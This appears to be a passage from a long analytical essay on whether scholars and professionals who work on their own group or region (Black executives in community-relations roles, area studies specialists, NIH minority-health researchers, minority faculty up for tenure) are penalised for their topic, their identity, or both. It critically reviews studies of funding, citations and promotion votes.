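Whether consistency causes success is less clear. A graduate with a secure post can pursue one subject for years, while someone on short contracts may have to study whatever the next employer funds. Secure employment would then cause the consistency rather than result from it. Readers may also reward consistency without typecasting anyone, through the pivot penalty, in which a work's impact falls as its author moves further from earlier research.

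The fact that a sociologist became an adviser also doesn't show whether they could have changed topic. The favourable result for race research is evidence against a penalty for the topic, at least in who becomes an adviser, but a Black sociologist could still face a penalty for their identity while studying a rewarded subject.

### Black executives in jobs dealing with Black communities

American companies created something close to an origin-based niche when they began hiring Black managers in the 1960s and 1970s. Until then they had largely kept Black graduates out of office work. *Moving Up, Moving Out*, a history of Chicago's Black middle class, notes that in 1960 the city's employment bureaus reported that 98% of white-collar job orders excluded African Americans. Boycotts, riots and federal pressure then gave companies reasons to change. In 1972 the brewer Schlitz, which made more than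 15% of its sales to Black customers and wanted to avoid a boycott, agreed to open 185 white-collar jobs to African Americans.

*Black Corporate Executives* (Collins-Lowry, 1996) draws on two sets of interviews with the most successful Black executives in Chicago's major corporations. Companies had moved many of them into what Collins-Lowry calls "racialized" jobs, such as running affirmative action programmes or dealing with Black customers and neighbourhoods. One described himself as "the head Black in charge of Black people". The jobs brought these executives into corporate management and an upper-middle-class life, but also took them away from planning and production, the departments from which companies usually chose their leaders.

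The jobs were also insecure. According to a press release from the University of Illinois at Chicago, where the sociologist worked, companies felt less pressure to employ people in these roles when politics turned more conservative in the 1980s, and many of the jobs disappeared. Even a specialist who does excellent work can lose the job if the outside pressure that created it fades, and typecasting then makes it harder to find another.

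A year after the book, the same sociologist argued in *Black Mobility in White Corporations* (Collins, 1997) that restricted roles had eroded Black executives' skills over time, drawing on career interviews with 76 of them. A manager who spends ten years in community relations doesn't learn to run a factory. If the company then refuses her a production job, it may be right about what she can do now, even though it caused the gap. In the worked example, the share of niche specialists who can do general work would fall the longer they stayed in the niche, perhaps from 30% to 10%, and one general paper would no longer be enough to win an interview.

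People who have been typecast need a chance to show their skill, while people who have lost it need training or a spell in another department. A company could find out which problem it has by giving managers from both kinds of job the same trial assignment and having it graded by assessors who don't know their backgrounds. If the managers from racialised jobs did equally well but still won fewer promotions, lost skill would not explain the gap.

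The interviews can't show whether the job itself caused managers to stall. The sample is small, at 76 people, and all of them had reached high positions, so it misses managers who left early or never rose. It also includes no white managers. If white managers had also stalled after ten years in community relations, the job would be the more likely cause.

Black executives may also have faced limits on promotion whatever job they took. Woodson (2023) studied more than 100 Black professionals at prestigious firms, where Black employees leave sooner and receive far fewer promotions than white colleagues. He concluded that the biggest obstacle was the unease they felt in very white workplaces. Dobbin (2023) notes that Black Americans' progress into corporate management stalled generally during the 1980s, when the executives in Chicago were worrying about their jobs. Some of the apparent effect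 of racialised work could therefore be an identity penalty or a wider change in hiring.

What these executives would have done otherwise also matters. Sears turned down Charles Harrison, an industrial designer with a master's degree, in 1956 because of an unwritten policy against hiring Black people. It hired him as a designer in 1961, so at least some Black professionals could get mainstream jobs. As with the invented figures for safety researchers, community relations may have kept those people from reaching the top while opening a corporate career to others whom no company would otherwise have hired.

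## What happened to scholars who built careers on area studies?

Many of the jobs that Chicago's corporations created for Black executives disappeared once the political pressure behind them faded. American area studies also grew out of political pressure, from the Second World War and the Cold War. It has existed longer, so there is more evidence on what happens to specialists as demand for them rises and falls.

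### How the jobs came about

US universities had produced no more than 60 PhDs on the non-Western world by 1940 (Szanton, 2002, *The Politics of Knowledge*). During the Second World War, many of the country's few specialists analysed intelligence for the Office of Strategic Services, a forerunner of the CIA, and helped train officers for overseas postings. Most returned to universities afterwards. By then, leading universities and foundations had decided that Americans knew too little about the places where the United States was competing with the Soviet Union.

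The Ford Foundation paid for much of the expansion of area studies. In 1951 it began awarding fellowships that covered two years of language and regional training, then two years of research abroad and writing up. The fellowships had supported about 2,050 doctoral students by 1972. Ford spent more than $270 million on area studies between 1951 and 1966.

The federal government joined in after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. A year later Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, and a part of it called Title VI paid for regional centres, language teaching and graduate fellowships. In the mid-1960s the programme awarded more than 2,500 academic-year fellowships a year, according to Koppel (1995), in *Refugees or Settlers?*

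A scholar could build most of a career on area studies funding. *The Decline and Fall of Area Studies*, published by Foreign Exchanges, is by a specialist in Islam in northern Nigeria who went to Senegal on a government Fulbright scholarship and held a Title VI fellowship during a master's degree. Foundations then paid for the scholar's doctoral fieldwork. The scholar later spent a year at the Wilson Center, a research institute that Congress created.

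Universities at first put many area specialists in separate departments, such as South Asian studies. By the 1970s, however, most graduate students who specialised in the non-Western world were training in ordinary departments, such as history or political science, and finding jobs there. Szanton says nearly all of them had at least two identities, such as historian and China scholar. The regional centres did well because they organised lectures and language courses without trying to become departments. But departments decide whom to hire and promote, so colleagues in a discipline judged area specialists even though outside funders paid for their regional knowledge.

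### Who filled them

Most early area studies specialists did not come from the regions they studied. Szanton notes that nearly all staff and students at US universities after the war were of European descent. The fellowships taught them languages they had not grown up with. Koppel adds that former Peace Corps volunteers, Vietnam veterans and people from the anti-war movement took up Asian studies in the 1960s and 1970s.

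In German history, by contrast, émigrés changed what the whole specialism was about, although Western Europe was never a priority for area studies funding. Fritz Stern and George Mosse both fled Nazi Germany when young and became leading historians of it in the United States. Epstein (2013), in *German Historians at the Back of the Pack*, cites the argument that their concerns led other historians to see the Holocaust as the defining moment in German history.

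Title VI also affected who could enter the field. Magdó (2026) explains in *Title VI Today and the Future(s) of SEEES* that its fellowships go to US citizens, nationals and permanent residents. The American daughter of Nigerian immigrants could use one to learn Hausa, but a Nigerian student on a visa could not. None of these accounts gives the number of specialists who came from the region they studied, so the history of area studies is better evidence about regional expertise in general than about scholars who study their own region.

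### Does regional knowledge count as an achievement?

Economists were prominent in early area studies, but by the time Szanton was writing, few economists in the United States paid it any attention. In political science, the disagreement became an open dispute in the 1990s. The best-known critic was Robert Bates, a Harvard political scientist who had spent years studying African politics. He argued that area studies had failed to produce scientific knowledge. He wanted political scientists to keep their local knowledge but use it to build and test general explanations, often with game theory, which models how people choose when the result depends on what others do.

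Busse, Valbjørn and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualizing the Contextualizers*, summarise what each side said about the other. Critics accused area specialists of weak methods, of preferring description to explanation, and of "regional narcissism". Area specialists replied that their critics followed fashions, built abstract models that revealed little about how people behave, and were blind to their own Western perspective. Szanton adds that the scholars most resistant to area studies are often area specialists themselves, in the study of the United States.

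The two positions lead to different hiring decisions. Suppose a political science department is choosing between someone who spent four years learning Hausa and doing fieldwork in Kano, and someone who spent four years learning statistics and comparing forty countries from published data. Bates would value the Hausa to the extent that it helps explain something that might also be true outside Nigeria. An area specialist would treat fluency and fieldwork as marks of good scholarship in themselves, and might doubt that the other candidate could spot an error in the Nigerian data. The department also decides on tenure, so the Hausa speaker has to meet its standard as well as that of area specialists, despite having had less time to learn its methods.

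Funding for area studies had been shrinking long before this dispute. Title VI funding fell by 40% in real terms between the mid-1960s and the early 1990s, and from the mid-1980s the programme awarded only 600 to 800 academic-year fellowships a year. Koppel also saw universities favouring disciplines again. After the Cold War, some large foundations withdrew, and the two national councils that ran the main area studies committees dissolved them.

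Regional specialists therefore probably found tenure harder to get, but the evidence is indirect because none of these writers compares tenure rates. The problem may also be partly specific to the United States. In interviews from the 2000s that Busse and colleagues cite, scholars there were more concerned about the dispute than scholars in Europe.

### Regional work that became general theory

The careers of some area specialists show that regional research can produce theory, despite claims that it can't. Guillermo O'Donnell, an Argentine political scientist, studied South America when many of his colleagues expected economic development to bring democracy. Yet the military had seized power in Brazil and Argentina, two of the most industrialised countries on the continent. O'Donnell argued that a certain stage of industrialisation could lead to what he called bureaucratic authoritarianism,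 in which officers and technical experts rule together and shut workers out of politics. Political scientists working on other regions then had to reconsider the link between wealth and democracy.

James Scott, an American, lived in a Malaysian rice-farming village and noticed that poor villagers almost never rebelled. They resisted by working slowly, pilfering and pretending not to understand. His book about them, *Weapons of the Weak*, gave scholars a way to study resistance in places where nobody protests openly.

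Albert Hirschman, an economist born in Berlin, was puzzled that service on the Nigerian railways got worse after they began to lose customers to private lorries. As Aigner and colleagues retell it, he reasoned that when customers could leave, the railway no longer received the complaints that might have made it improve. That became the argument of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which people have since applied to many other organisations.

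Each of them explained something that mattered to colleagues with no interest in the region, but only O'Donnell came from the region he studied. He is also the only one who did among the scholars behind six ideas, including his and Scott's, that Szanton names as having begun in regional research and challenged established theories. The six are not a representative sample, and they leave out the Indian historians who founded Subaltern Studies, which another contributor to Szanton's book credits with redirecting research on South Asia. Still, the list suggests that outsiders with money to travel had more chances to turn local observations into famous theories. Aigner and colleagues suspect that many important ideas remain undiscovered because economists outside the main centres lack a receptive audience.

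### The country studied and the author's location

An economist in Nairobi who writes about Kenya could be at a disadvantage because of their topic or their location. Two large studies measure these effects separately.

Das, Do and colleagues (2013), in *U.S. and them*, sorted 76,046 empirical economics papers from 1985 to 2005 by the country they were about. In a World Bank blog post, they report 36,649 papers on the United States over roughly the same period, 5 on Benin and 4 on Burundi. Economists write more about large, rich countries, which explains most of the difference. The United States and most of sub-Saharan Africa both have about as many papers as their economies would predict, so there is no sign that African countries receive less research because they are African.

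Das and colleagues found that papers about the United States were 2.5 percentage points more likely than papers about other countries to appear in the top five economics journals, even after accounting for the authors' institutions and field of study. That gap is large, since only 1.5% of papers about other countries appeared there. The advantage disappeared in the next tier of general journals, where papers on Britain and the rest of Europe did better.

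The penalty seems to come from the paper's topic, because it remains when authors have similar employers. But it applies to every country except the United States, and the comparison can't show whether editors care about the country itself or whether American data are better. Experiments that vary only the country named in a title can better separate these explanations.

Aigner and colleagues looked instead at where authors work. Authors in the United States accounted for 65% of authorship in the top ten journals between 2016 and 2021, although the country produced only 16% of the world's output. Aigner and colleagues then estimated how an author's location affects an article's chance of appearing in one of those journals, holding constant its citations per year and its year of publication. In the model's baseline case, an article by authors based only in the United States has odds of 0.183,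 which is a probability of 0.183 / 1.183, or 15.5%. For authors based only in developing countries, the model multiplies those odds by 0.078:

0.183 × 0.078 ≈ 0.014, or a probability of about 1.4%

If authors in a developing country write with colleagues in the United States, the multiplier is 0.730 and the probability rises to 11.8%. A co-author may improve the paper or know how the journals work. Economists who find American co-authors may also be unusually well connected to begin with.

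Citations are a poor measure of quality here because articles in top journals get more readers, and one study that Aigner and colleagues cite found that economists were 50% more likely to cite work from their own country. Aigner and colleagues' estimate also doesn't account for the country studied. If economists in Nairobi mostly write about Kenya, part of the gap they face could be the topic penalty that Das and colleagues measured. We also can't tell from published articles how many authors these journals rejected.

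A Kenyan scholar at Harvard who writes about Kenya works in a favoured location but on a less favoured topic. If she switches to American data, she has both advantages, while a colleague in Nairobi who makes the same switch is still disadvantaged by location.

In economics journals that specialise in area studies, the share of authorship from developing countries rose from 12.6% in 1980–99 to 55.7% in 2000–21, though some of the rise may be because the database came to include more of these journals. Over the same period, the share in the top ten economics journals rose only from 3.4% to 5.0%. Articles in area studies journals also receive the fewest citations of any field, at 0.2 a year, compared with 1.0 in general journals.

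### Why many Latin American scholars stay out of "Latin American studies"

Scholars working in Latin America produce 1.7% of the research on the region in a major citation index. Over ten years, scholars based elsewhere wrote 86% of the content in the two leading Latin American studies journals. To find out why, Mu and Pereyra-Rojas interviewed 30 scholars in 2011 for *Impact on Society versus Impact on Knowledge* (2015). Half worked in Argentina, Brazil, Chile or Mexico, and half in the United States or Britain.

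Many of the scholars in Latin America weren't trying to publish in foreign journals. Fourteen of the fifteen favoured local journals and publishers, which are quicker and reach the people they want to influence. They complained of endless rounds of editing and arrogant reviewers at foreign journals. One said, "Their research questions are not our research questions." A Chilean interviewee took up sociology because of the country's political troubles. A Chilean who studies Chile can simply be a sociologist, but an American who does so is likely to become a Latin Americanist.

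Latin American scholars also had less choice of topic because of funding. All ten who discussed this said their research had to serve the needs of whoever paid for it. A historian in Mexico said her institute had imposed regional history on her, and she worked on women's history on the side because nobody was interested in it. All fifteen scholars in the United States and Britain said they could choose their own topics.

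This difference seems to depend more on where people work than on where they come from. Only nine of the 30 were born in the United States and the rest in Latin America, so at least six of the 15 who had this freedom had left the region. Emigrating may have given them more choice of topic, or universities abroad may have hired people who already had more choice.

Mu and Pereyra-Rojas conclude that poor English and scarce resources are not the main reasons for staying out, noting that one of the leading journals accepts articles in Spanish and Portuguese. That conclusion is too strong for 30 interviews with people found through the lead researcher's contacts, most of them over 50. People who have struggled to publish in a journal may also say later that they never wanted to. One of the Chilean scholars said she had tried to publish in the United States but lacked the time because of her working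 conditions, which suggests that scarce resources were a reason in her case.

### How demand for a country limits careers

History departments often advertise for a historian of a particular country or region, so a specialist's career depends on how many departments want that specialty. Epstein was surprised to learn that she was Amherst College's first tenure-track historian of Germany when it hired her in 2000. German history was the smallest of the four main fields in modern European history, though its historians tended to think of it as a strong field, perhaps the strongest. In 2010 the United States had 990 historians of Britain, 668 of Russia, 605 of France and 592 of Germany.

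A historian of Germany can't easily apply for posts in Russian history, however good her work is. The Cold War may help explain why Russia's total was higher than France's or Germany's, but these totals include people hired over several decades and don't show how many candidates competed for each job.

Demand can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the specialists' work. Foreign Exchanges quotes the journalist David Halberstam on the State Department's China experts, who "had their careers destroyed" after the Communists won in 1949. Politicians no longer trusted these experts, even though the United States needed to understand China more than ever.

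### The Title VI cuts of 2025 and 2026

On 10 September 2025, universities with Title VI grants learned that the U.S. Department of Education was ending seven programmes, including the regional centres and the language fellowships (*Notice of Non-Continuation of Grant Award*, 2025). The department said it was ending them because international and foreign language education was not a priority of the administration. It had already moved the money elsewhere. According to *Funding for International Education Terminated*, a notice from NAICU, an association of private universities, $86 million went to historically Black colleges and universities as a one-time investment.

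All 228 grant holders received the same notice, whatever the quality of their work. At least 80 centres and programmes appealed, often citing their performance records, according to Magdó, who helps run a centre in Pittsburgh and sits on the board of the council that represents such centres. The department rejected the appeals with another standard letter. About 1,900 students lost fellowships worth more than $30 million, and universities replaced only some of the money.

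In January 2026, Congress voted to restore the funding, giving the department's international programmes $80.6 million for the year (Knott, 2026, *White House Tries to Cancel Millions for International Ed Programs*). On 25 September, the White House moved to cancel $70 million for what it called "woke international education". An administration may withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request, but these funds would expire in five days, at the end of the financial year.

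The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, considers this manoeuvre illegal and repeated its view four days later (Spitalniak, 2026, *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback*). The Republican senator who chairs the appropriations committee agreed. JNCL, a group that lobbies for language teaching, warned in *White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to rescind $810 million* that the year's applicants might receive nothing. Supporters of international education also worried that the cuts would reduce the supply of language specialists (Blake, 2026, *How Trump’s Pocket Rescissions Could Affect Higher Ed*). By early October, university groups were urging Congress to reverse the cuts, and seven states had challenged the administration's wider effort to withhold approved funds (Nair, 2026, *Trump targets $70m in international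 education funding as opposition grows*).

Funding has been unreliable despite votes from both parties in Congress, so a student starting a five-year doctorate can't count on it. The Foreign Exchanges writer would no longer advise anyone to pursue a career in area studies. Local support has helped in places. For example, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill announced that it would close its six area studies centres, then revised the decision after receiving more than 400 pages of letters defending them.

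The effect of the cuts on people's jobs depended partly on tenure. A tenured historian of Ukraine, paid by a history department, may lose research money and graduate students but will probably keep her job. Magdó reports that universities froze or ended some posts in less commonly taught languages that were outside the tenure system, and that some centre staff received layoff notices. Language teachers are often native speakers, so the people whose jobs depended most directly on their background may have been among the easiest to dismiss, though Magdó gives no figures on the teachers' origins to confirm this.

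## Does research on race, gender or minority health hold back those who do it?

Setbacks in research on race, gender and minority health are hard to interpret because many of the researchers belong to the groups they study. A rejection could reflect a low opinion of the topic, prejudice against the applicant, or a weak proposal. The loss of US area studies grants in 2025 was easier to interpret, because the government ended them for everyone who held one, whatever their background. But the evidence on race, gender and minority health is better than for area studies, partly because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, records the applications it rejects as well as those it funds.

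### Separating the topic from the person

Suppose that equally good scientists have the following chances of winning a grant. The numbers are invented.

| | Studies cartilage | Studies health disparities |
|---|---|---|
| White scientist | 20% | 16% |
| Black scientist | 15% | 11% |

Black scientists are 5 points behind white scientists on any given topic (the identity penalty). Scientists of either race lose 4 points (the topic penalty) if they study health disparities, which are differences in health between social groups. A Black scientist who studies disparities is therefore 9 points behind a white scientist who studies cartilage, and switching to cartilage would close only 4 points of that gap.

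Some combinations of person and topic may carry an extra penalty. For example, the British readers rated a gay researcher as more biased only when he studied anti-queer prejudice. If grant reviewers reacted the same way to Black scientists who study racial disparities, the 11% in the table might be 6%, and switching topic would raise it by 9 percentage points.

A penalty for studying a topic can explain a racial gap only if one group studies that topic more than another. In economics, Antman and colleagues found that Black authors were no more likely than white authors to write dissertations on race, so a penalty for that topic would affect both groups about equally. In medical research, the groups' choice of topics differs much more.

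### Where Black scientists lose ground at the NIH

Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019), in *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, analysed 157,549 applications from 2011 to 2015 for the R01, a major NIH research grant. The NIH funded 10.7% of the applications from Black scientists and 17.7% of those from white scientists.

An NIH application goes first to a panel of scientists, which discusses and scores only about the better half of the applications it receives. One of the NIH's institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute, then decides whether to fund the work. Panels discussed 44.0% of Black scientists' applications and 57.4% of white scientists', and gave slightly worse scores to the Black scientists' applications they discussed. When scores were similar, the institutes funded both groups at similar rates.

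Hoppe and colleagues used software to sort the applications into 150 clusters by wording. Eight of the 150 clusters contained 37.5% of Black scientists' applications. Typical words in these eight included "disparity", "socioeconomic" and "adolescent", and six of them had award rates clearly below average. White scientists also did worse than usual in these clusters, which suggests that the topics themselves reduced the chance of an award. But Black scientists did worse than white scientists in both the more and the less successful clusters, so topic can't be the whole explanation.

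Some topics outside minority health also had low award rates. Rates ranged from 7.5% for a cluster on ovaries and fertility to 28.7% for one on the sense of smell.

### How much of the gap does topic explain?

Hoppe and colleagues report that topic choice accounts for over 20% of the funding gap, which may not mean a fifth of the 7-point difference between 10.7% and 17.7%. Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues (2022) go further in *Intersectional inequalities in science*, describing the gap as "largely explained" by topic.

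The 20% refers to a smaller gap, the one among new applications that panels had discussed. After Hoppe and colleagues adjusted for career stage, publications, past grants and institution, a white scientist had a 28% chance of an award and a Black scientist's chance was 3.2 percentage points lower. Adjusting for topic as well reduced the gap by about a fifth, to 2.5 points.

Topic mattered much less at the earlier stage, where the gap between Black and white scientists was larger. White scientists' applications had a 54% chance of being discussed. For Black scientists, the chance was 8.6 percentage points lower before adjusting for topic and 8.2 points lower afterwards.

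Multiplying the chances at the two stages gives a rough estimate of topic's overall contribution:

white scientists: 0.54 × 0.28 = 15.1%

Black scientists, ignoring topic: 0.454 × 0.248 = 11.3%

Black scientists, adjusting for topic: 0.458 × 0.255 = 11.7%

Accounting for topic shrinks the funding gap from about 3.9 points to 3.4, so topic explains roughly 11% of it. This is an approximation, because it combines averages from separate models, but it is about half the usually quoted figure. Together, the factors that Hoppe and colleagues measured, including topic, explained 42% of the observed difference in funding. The rest could reflect bias, unmeasured differences between applications, or both.

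Hoppe and colleagues found no sign that the topics reviewers favoured led to better science, though reviewers might have favoured them because they expected it. Grants in the topics least likely to be funded typically led to more influential papers than grants in the topics most likely to be funded. This comparison somewhat favours the unpopular topics, because if panels fund only the best 8% of proposals on one topic and the best 28% on another, the first group should be stronger on average. Still, panels' scores barely predicted how influential the resulting papers would be, so stricter selection may not have made much difference.

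### Reviewers or institutes?

Hoppe and colleagues suspected that reviewers preferred certain topics. Lauer, Doyle and colleagues tested this in *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, using 96,697 first-time applications from the same data. Lauer had also worked on the original study.

Half of Black scientists' applications to the NIH fell into 15 topics. Review panels discussed 47.2% of all applications on those topics and 45.8% of the rest, and gave both sets of applications similar scores. Yet the NIH funded 8.2% of applications on the 15 topics and 8.8% of the others.

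The difference arose because applications on topics that many Black scientists chose were more likely to go to NIH institutes with low award rates. Award rates vary widely across the 24 NIH institutes and centres that award grants. The National Eye Institute funded 15.5% of the applications in the data, while the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities funded 6.2%. Once Lauer and colleagues took each institute's award rate into account, the disadvantage of the 15 topics disappeared.

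Scientists who study these topics are still less likely to be funded, so the topic penalty remains. But training reviewers to value minority health research wouldn't remove it, because they already score it about as highly as other research. The NIH or Congress would have to make more money available for such grants.

A bigger budget for the minority health institute might not be enough. In 2015 it received $269 million and the eye institute $684 million, but the eye institute had far more applications. Divided by the number of applications in the five-year data, the two budgets are nearly equal, at about $324,000 for minority health and $338,000 for eyes. The minority health institute therefore probably spent a larger share of its budget on things other than R01 grants. If so, a researcher in minority health might do better to apply for another kind of grant than to change topic.

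In Lauer and colleagues' results, the racial gap was larger than the topic penalty. Their statistical model implies award rates of about 6.1% for Black scientists and 8.7% for everyone else, a difference of 2.6 points. The difference between the 15 topics and the rest was only 0.6 points. Adjusting for topic reduced the model's estimate of the racial gap by 5%, and adjusting for institutes' award rates reduced it by 14%. The gap also persisted after they adjusted for career stage and some features of the proposed research.

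Most Black scientists at the NIH would therefore gain little by changing topic. The rest of the gap may not be an identity penalty, though. Lauer and colleagues didn't adjust for publications or institutions, and Hoppe and colleagues found that Black applicants were more likely to work at universities with little NIH funding and less likely to have won a major grant before. Past discrimination may have caused some of those differences, but they would still lead to a funding gap even if reviewers treated every application identically.

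### Citations between and within topics

Citations also affect scientists' careers, because committees use them in hiring and promotion. Kozlowski and colleagues collected 5.4 million articles by first authors based in the United States, published between 2008 and 2019. They sorted those in health, the social sciences, the humanities and professional fields into 500 topics. Articles averaged 4.37 citations in the least-cited topic and 15.74 in the most-cited one, with a mean of 9.25 across topics.

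Topics with more white and Asian male authors tended to receive more citations. Black and Latino authors were more common in topics such as racial discrimination, and women in topics such as gender-based violence and nursing.

A topic may have a low citation average because few people study it and write papers that could cite the existing ones, not because other scholars look down on it. Scholars who work on it can still suffer when a committee compares total citations. Ten average papers have about 44 citations in the least-cited topic and about 157 in the most-cited. A committee that ignores this difference will penalise the scholar in the least-cited topic, even if it has no opinion about the topic itself.

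Among researchers working on the same topics, the clearest difference in citations was between men and women. In health research, men of every racial group were cited more than women. In the social sciences, Black, white and Latina women were cited least. Black and white men caught up with Asian men in the most popular topics, but Latino men and Asian women did less well there.

Kozlowski and colleagues' finding that Black and white men receive similar numbers of citations on the same topics is only weak evidence against a racial penalty in citations, because their method would make such a penalty hard to detect. They used surnames to estimate race. If 70% of people with a surname are Black and 30% are white, 70% of the citations of each author with that surname count towards the Black average and 30% towards the white one. The "Black" average therefore includes many white authors, which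 pulls the two averages together. The gender gap is more reliable because first names usually distinguish men from women better than surnames distinguish Black from white Americans.

The gap within topics also has several possible causes. Readers may undervalue women's work, and the women in the data may have been younger, at less prestigious universities or less able to travel to conferences. Kozlowski and colleagues acknowledge that career age and institutional prestige may matter and call for causal models that include both.

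### What scholars say about how colleagues treat their work

Grant and citation data can't show how a department treats someone from day to day. For *Epistemic Exclusion*, Settles, Jones and colleagues interviewed 118 Asian, Black, Latino and Native American academics at one largely white research university. Epistemic exclusion occurs when a field's norms about good research, combined with bias about who is competent, lead people to devalue scholarship. The theory therefore predicts that scholars are penalized both for their topic and for their identity, and holds that each penalty can hide the other.

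Many interviewees described rules that put their topics at a disadvantage. One department counted only eight journals as top-tier and required publications in them for tenure. Specialist journals on ethnic minorities have fewer readers and lower citation scores, so work in them counted for less. One scholar followed advice to aim for mainstream journals and spent "enormous amounts of time" submitting to journals that had never published similar work. Another had been open about doing international research when hired, but the head of department later said that "we don't do international work here".

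Other complaints were about how colleagues treated the interviewees themselves. Interviewees said that colleagues questioned their competence until they proved it, or overlooked their achievements. One ran a programme that had almost disappeared from the department's website, although it had five or ten times as much grant funding as the rest of the department combined.

The interviewers didn't ask about epistemic exclusion. It came up mostly when they asked whether people felt valued, so the questions are less likely to have prompted the answers. But only 35% of the invited Black, Latino and Native American academics took part, and only 23% of the invited Asian academics. People with grievances may have been more eager to talk, or more afraid to. The study also had no white interviewees, so it can't show whether a white scholar with the same topic would have had the same experience.

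One interviewee said that people from minority groups in the department more often did applied research on social problems, which colleagues valued less than theory. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the colleagues were racially prejudiced or sincerely preferred theory. Even someone who sees these decisions up close may be unable to separate a penalty for a scholar's race from a penalty for the type of research.

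*Epistemic Exclusion of Women Faculty and Faculty of Color* (Settles, Jones and colleagues, 2022) did include white academics. It used a 2012 survey of 1,341 academics at one research university, 46% of those invited. Four questions measured how much people felt that colleagues devalued their scholarship, on a scale from 1 to 5. Black, Latino and Native American academics averaged 2.43, Asian academics 2.28 and white academics 2.11. Women averaged 2.38 and men 2.04.

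These differences are modest, and every group's average was below the midpoint of 3, so most people did not report feeling strongly devalued. White men scored lowest, at 1.99. Black, Latina and Native American women scored 2.48, close to the 2.39 for men from the same groups and the 2.35 for white women, so there is little evidence here that women from minority groups suffer a double disadvantage.

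People who felt devalued thought more often about leaving the university, in every racial group and among both men and women. But Black, Latino and Native American academics as a group didn't think about leaving significantly more often than white academics. The survey took place only once, so we can't tell whether feeling devalued made people want to leave or whether already unhappy people judged their colleagues more harshly.

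The four questions also combine the two penalties. One asked whether colleagues valued the respondent's research interests, which is mainly about the topic. Another asked whether colleagues expected less of the respondent than of others, which is about the person. Settles and colleagues averaged the answers, and the survey didn't record what anyone studied. A better survey would keep the answers separate and ask about research topics. It could then show, for example, whether white scholars of race felt that colleagues dismissed only their interests, while Black scholars of race felt that colleagues dismissed their competence too.

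Self-reports can show only how scholars perceive their treatment. Those perceptions matter, since a person who feels unwelcome may leave before any committee votes. But scholars may mistake a fair rejection for prejudice, or never find out that they lost votes to it.

### Votes on promotion and tenure

Masters-Waage, Spitzmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Underrepresented minority faculty in the USA face a double standard*, looked at votes in 1,571 promotion and tenure cases at five US universities. Black and Hispanic candidates received 7% more negative votes than white and Asian candidates and were 44% less likely to get unanimous support.

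The study found these racial gaps only in college committees' votes, not in departments' recommendations or provosts' decisions, according to Inside Higher Ed. The committee, which covers a whole college (arts and sciences, for example), votes after the candidate's department and before the provost, a senior university official.

The 44% is also easy to misread because it is a reduction in odds, not in probability. Just the Social Facts' *Significant at the 32% level* (2024), a blog post that reanalyses the data, gives the underlying odds ratio as 0.56. Suppose that 80% of white and Asian candidates get unanimous support, which is odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying 4 by 0.56 gives odds of 2.24 to 1, or 69%, so the chance falls by 11 percentage points in this example.

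Masters-Waage and colleagues suggest that members of college committees may rely more on racial stereotypes because they know less about candidates' research than departmental colleagues do. But committee members who don't understand the research may also rely on citation counts and journal names, which would put scholars of race at a disadvantage whatever their own race and could produce the same votes.

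The study did consider the h-index, the largest number h for which a scholar has h papers with at least h citations each. Committees judged Black and Hispanic candidates with below-average h-indexes more harshly than white and Asian candidates with similar ones, which Masters-Waage and colleagues call a double standard. However, Kozlowski and colleagues found that citations vary by topic, so two candidates with the same h-index may have done very differently by the standards of their own topics. The study adjusted for discipline, but each discipline contains many topics.

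### Critics of the promotion study

The blog post's most serious objection is that adjusting for the h-index shrinks the estimated racial gap in unanimous votes by about half, so that it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.315). The blogger concludes that the data can neither establish nor rule out a general bias. However, about 30% of the h-index figures are missing, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the calculation left out those candidates.

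In the statistical model, the double standard also favored some Black and Hispanic candidates. Those with low h-indexes did worse than similar white and Asian candidates, but those with high h-indexes did better. Masters-Waage and colleagues treated the disadvantage as a finding and the advantage as a question for future research. The blogger reasonably objects that both results came from the same model.

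In UnHerd (2024), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann complains that the researchers didn't register their hypothesis in advance, so they could have looked for a result that suited them. He also reports that Black and Hispanic candidates for full professor did better than white and Asian candidates with similar publications. But he refers to 8,933 cases rather than 1,571, so he may have counted some candidates more than once, which would make his results look more certain than they are.

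Peter Wood, president of the National Association of Scholars, points out in the James G. Martin Center's *A New College “Racism” Study Really May Be Peak Woke* that a negative vote is not a refusal, and that the study found no direct effect of race on the provost's decision. He is right, and this is a good reason not to cite the study as evidence that universities deny tenure to minority candidates more often. But Wood also accepts that committees' votes influenced provosts, so extra negative votes could still matter in close cases.

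### Does comparing candidates reduce the gap?

*Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure* (Masters-Waage, Madera and colleagues, 2026) used 1,804 decisions at six universities from the same research project. In about half, the department considered at least two candidates for the same rank in the same year. Comparing candidates might encourage committees to pay more attention to each candidate's work and less to stereotypes.

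Black and Hispanic candidates received about 10 percentage points more negative votes than white and Asian candidates when a department considered only one candidate, but the gap disappeared when it considered several together. After adjusting for productivity, department size and other differences, the researchers found that joint review reduced negative votes by 9 points for Black and Hispanic candidates and increased them by 3 points for others. Of 285 professors who had served on promotion committees, only 17% thought joint review would help minority candidates, while 43% thought separate review would.

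This result bears on the two penalties because a candidate's topic probably has little to do with whether a colleague comes up for promotion in the same year. If committees simply disliked research on race, they would dislike it whether they reviewed a candidate alone or alongside a colleague. A gap that disappears under joint review therefore suggests that committees were treating people differently. A second candidate may also have given committees a better standard for judging unfamiliar research.

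The finding needs replication before anyone relies on it. It concerns departments, where the 2024 study found no racial gap, even though the two studies used data from the same project. Joint review had no clear effect on unanimous votes. Masters-Waage and colleagues estimate that joint review made promotion 16.2% more likely for Black and Hispanic candidates, but they calculated this from its effect on departmental votes and found no clear difference when they tested provosts' decisions directly. An earlier draft also included the opposite prediction, which they dropped at a reviewer's suggestion, so a result in either direction would have fitted one of their hypotheses.

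### Studies that record candidates' topics

Both promotion studies adjusted for candidates' disciplines but not their topics, so they can't separate a penalty for a candidate's race from a penalty for their topic. The most useful missing comparison is between white scholars who study race and white scholars who don't, since the scholars' own race can't explain a gap between them.

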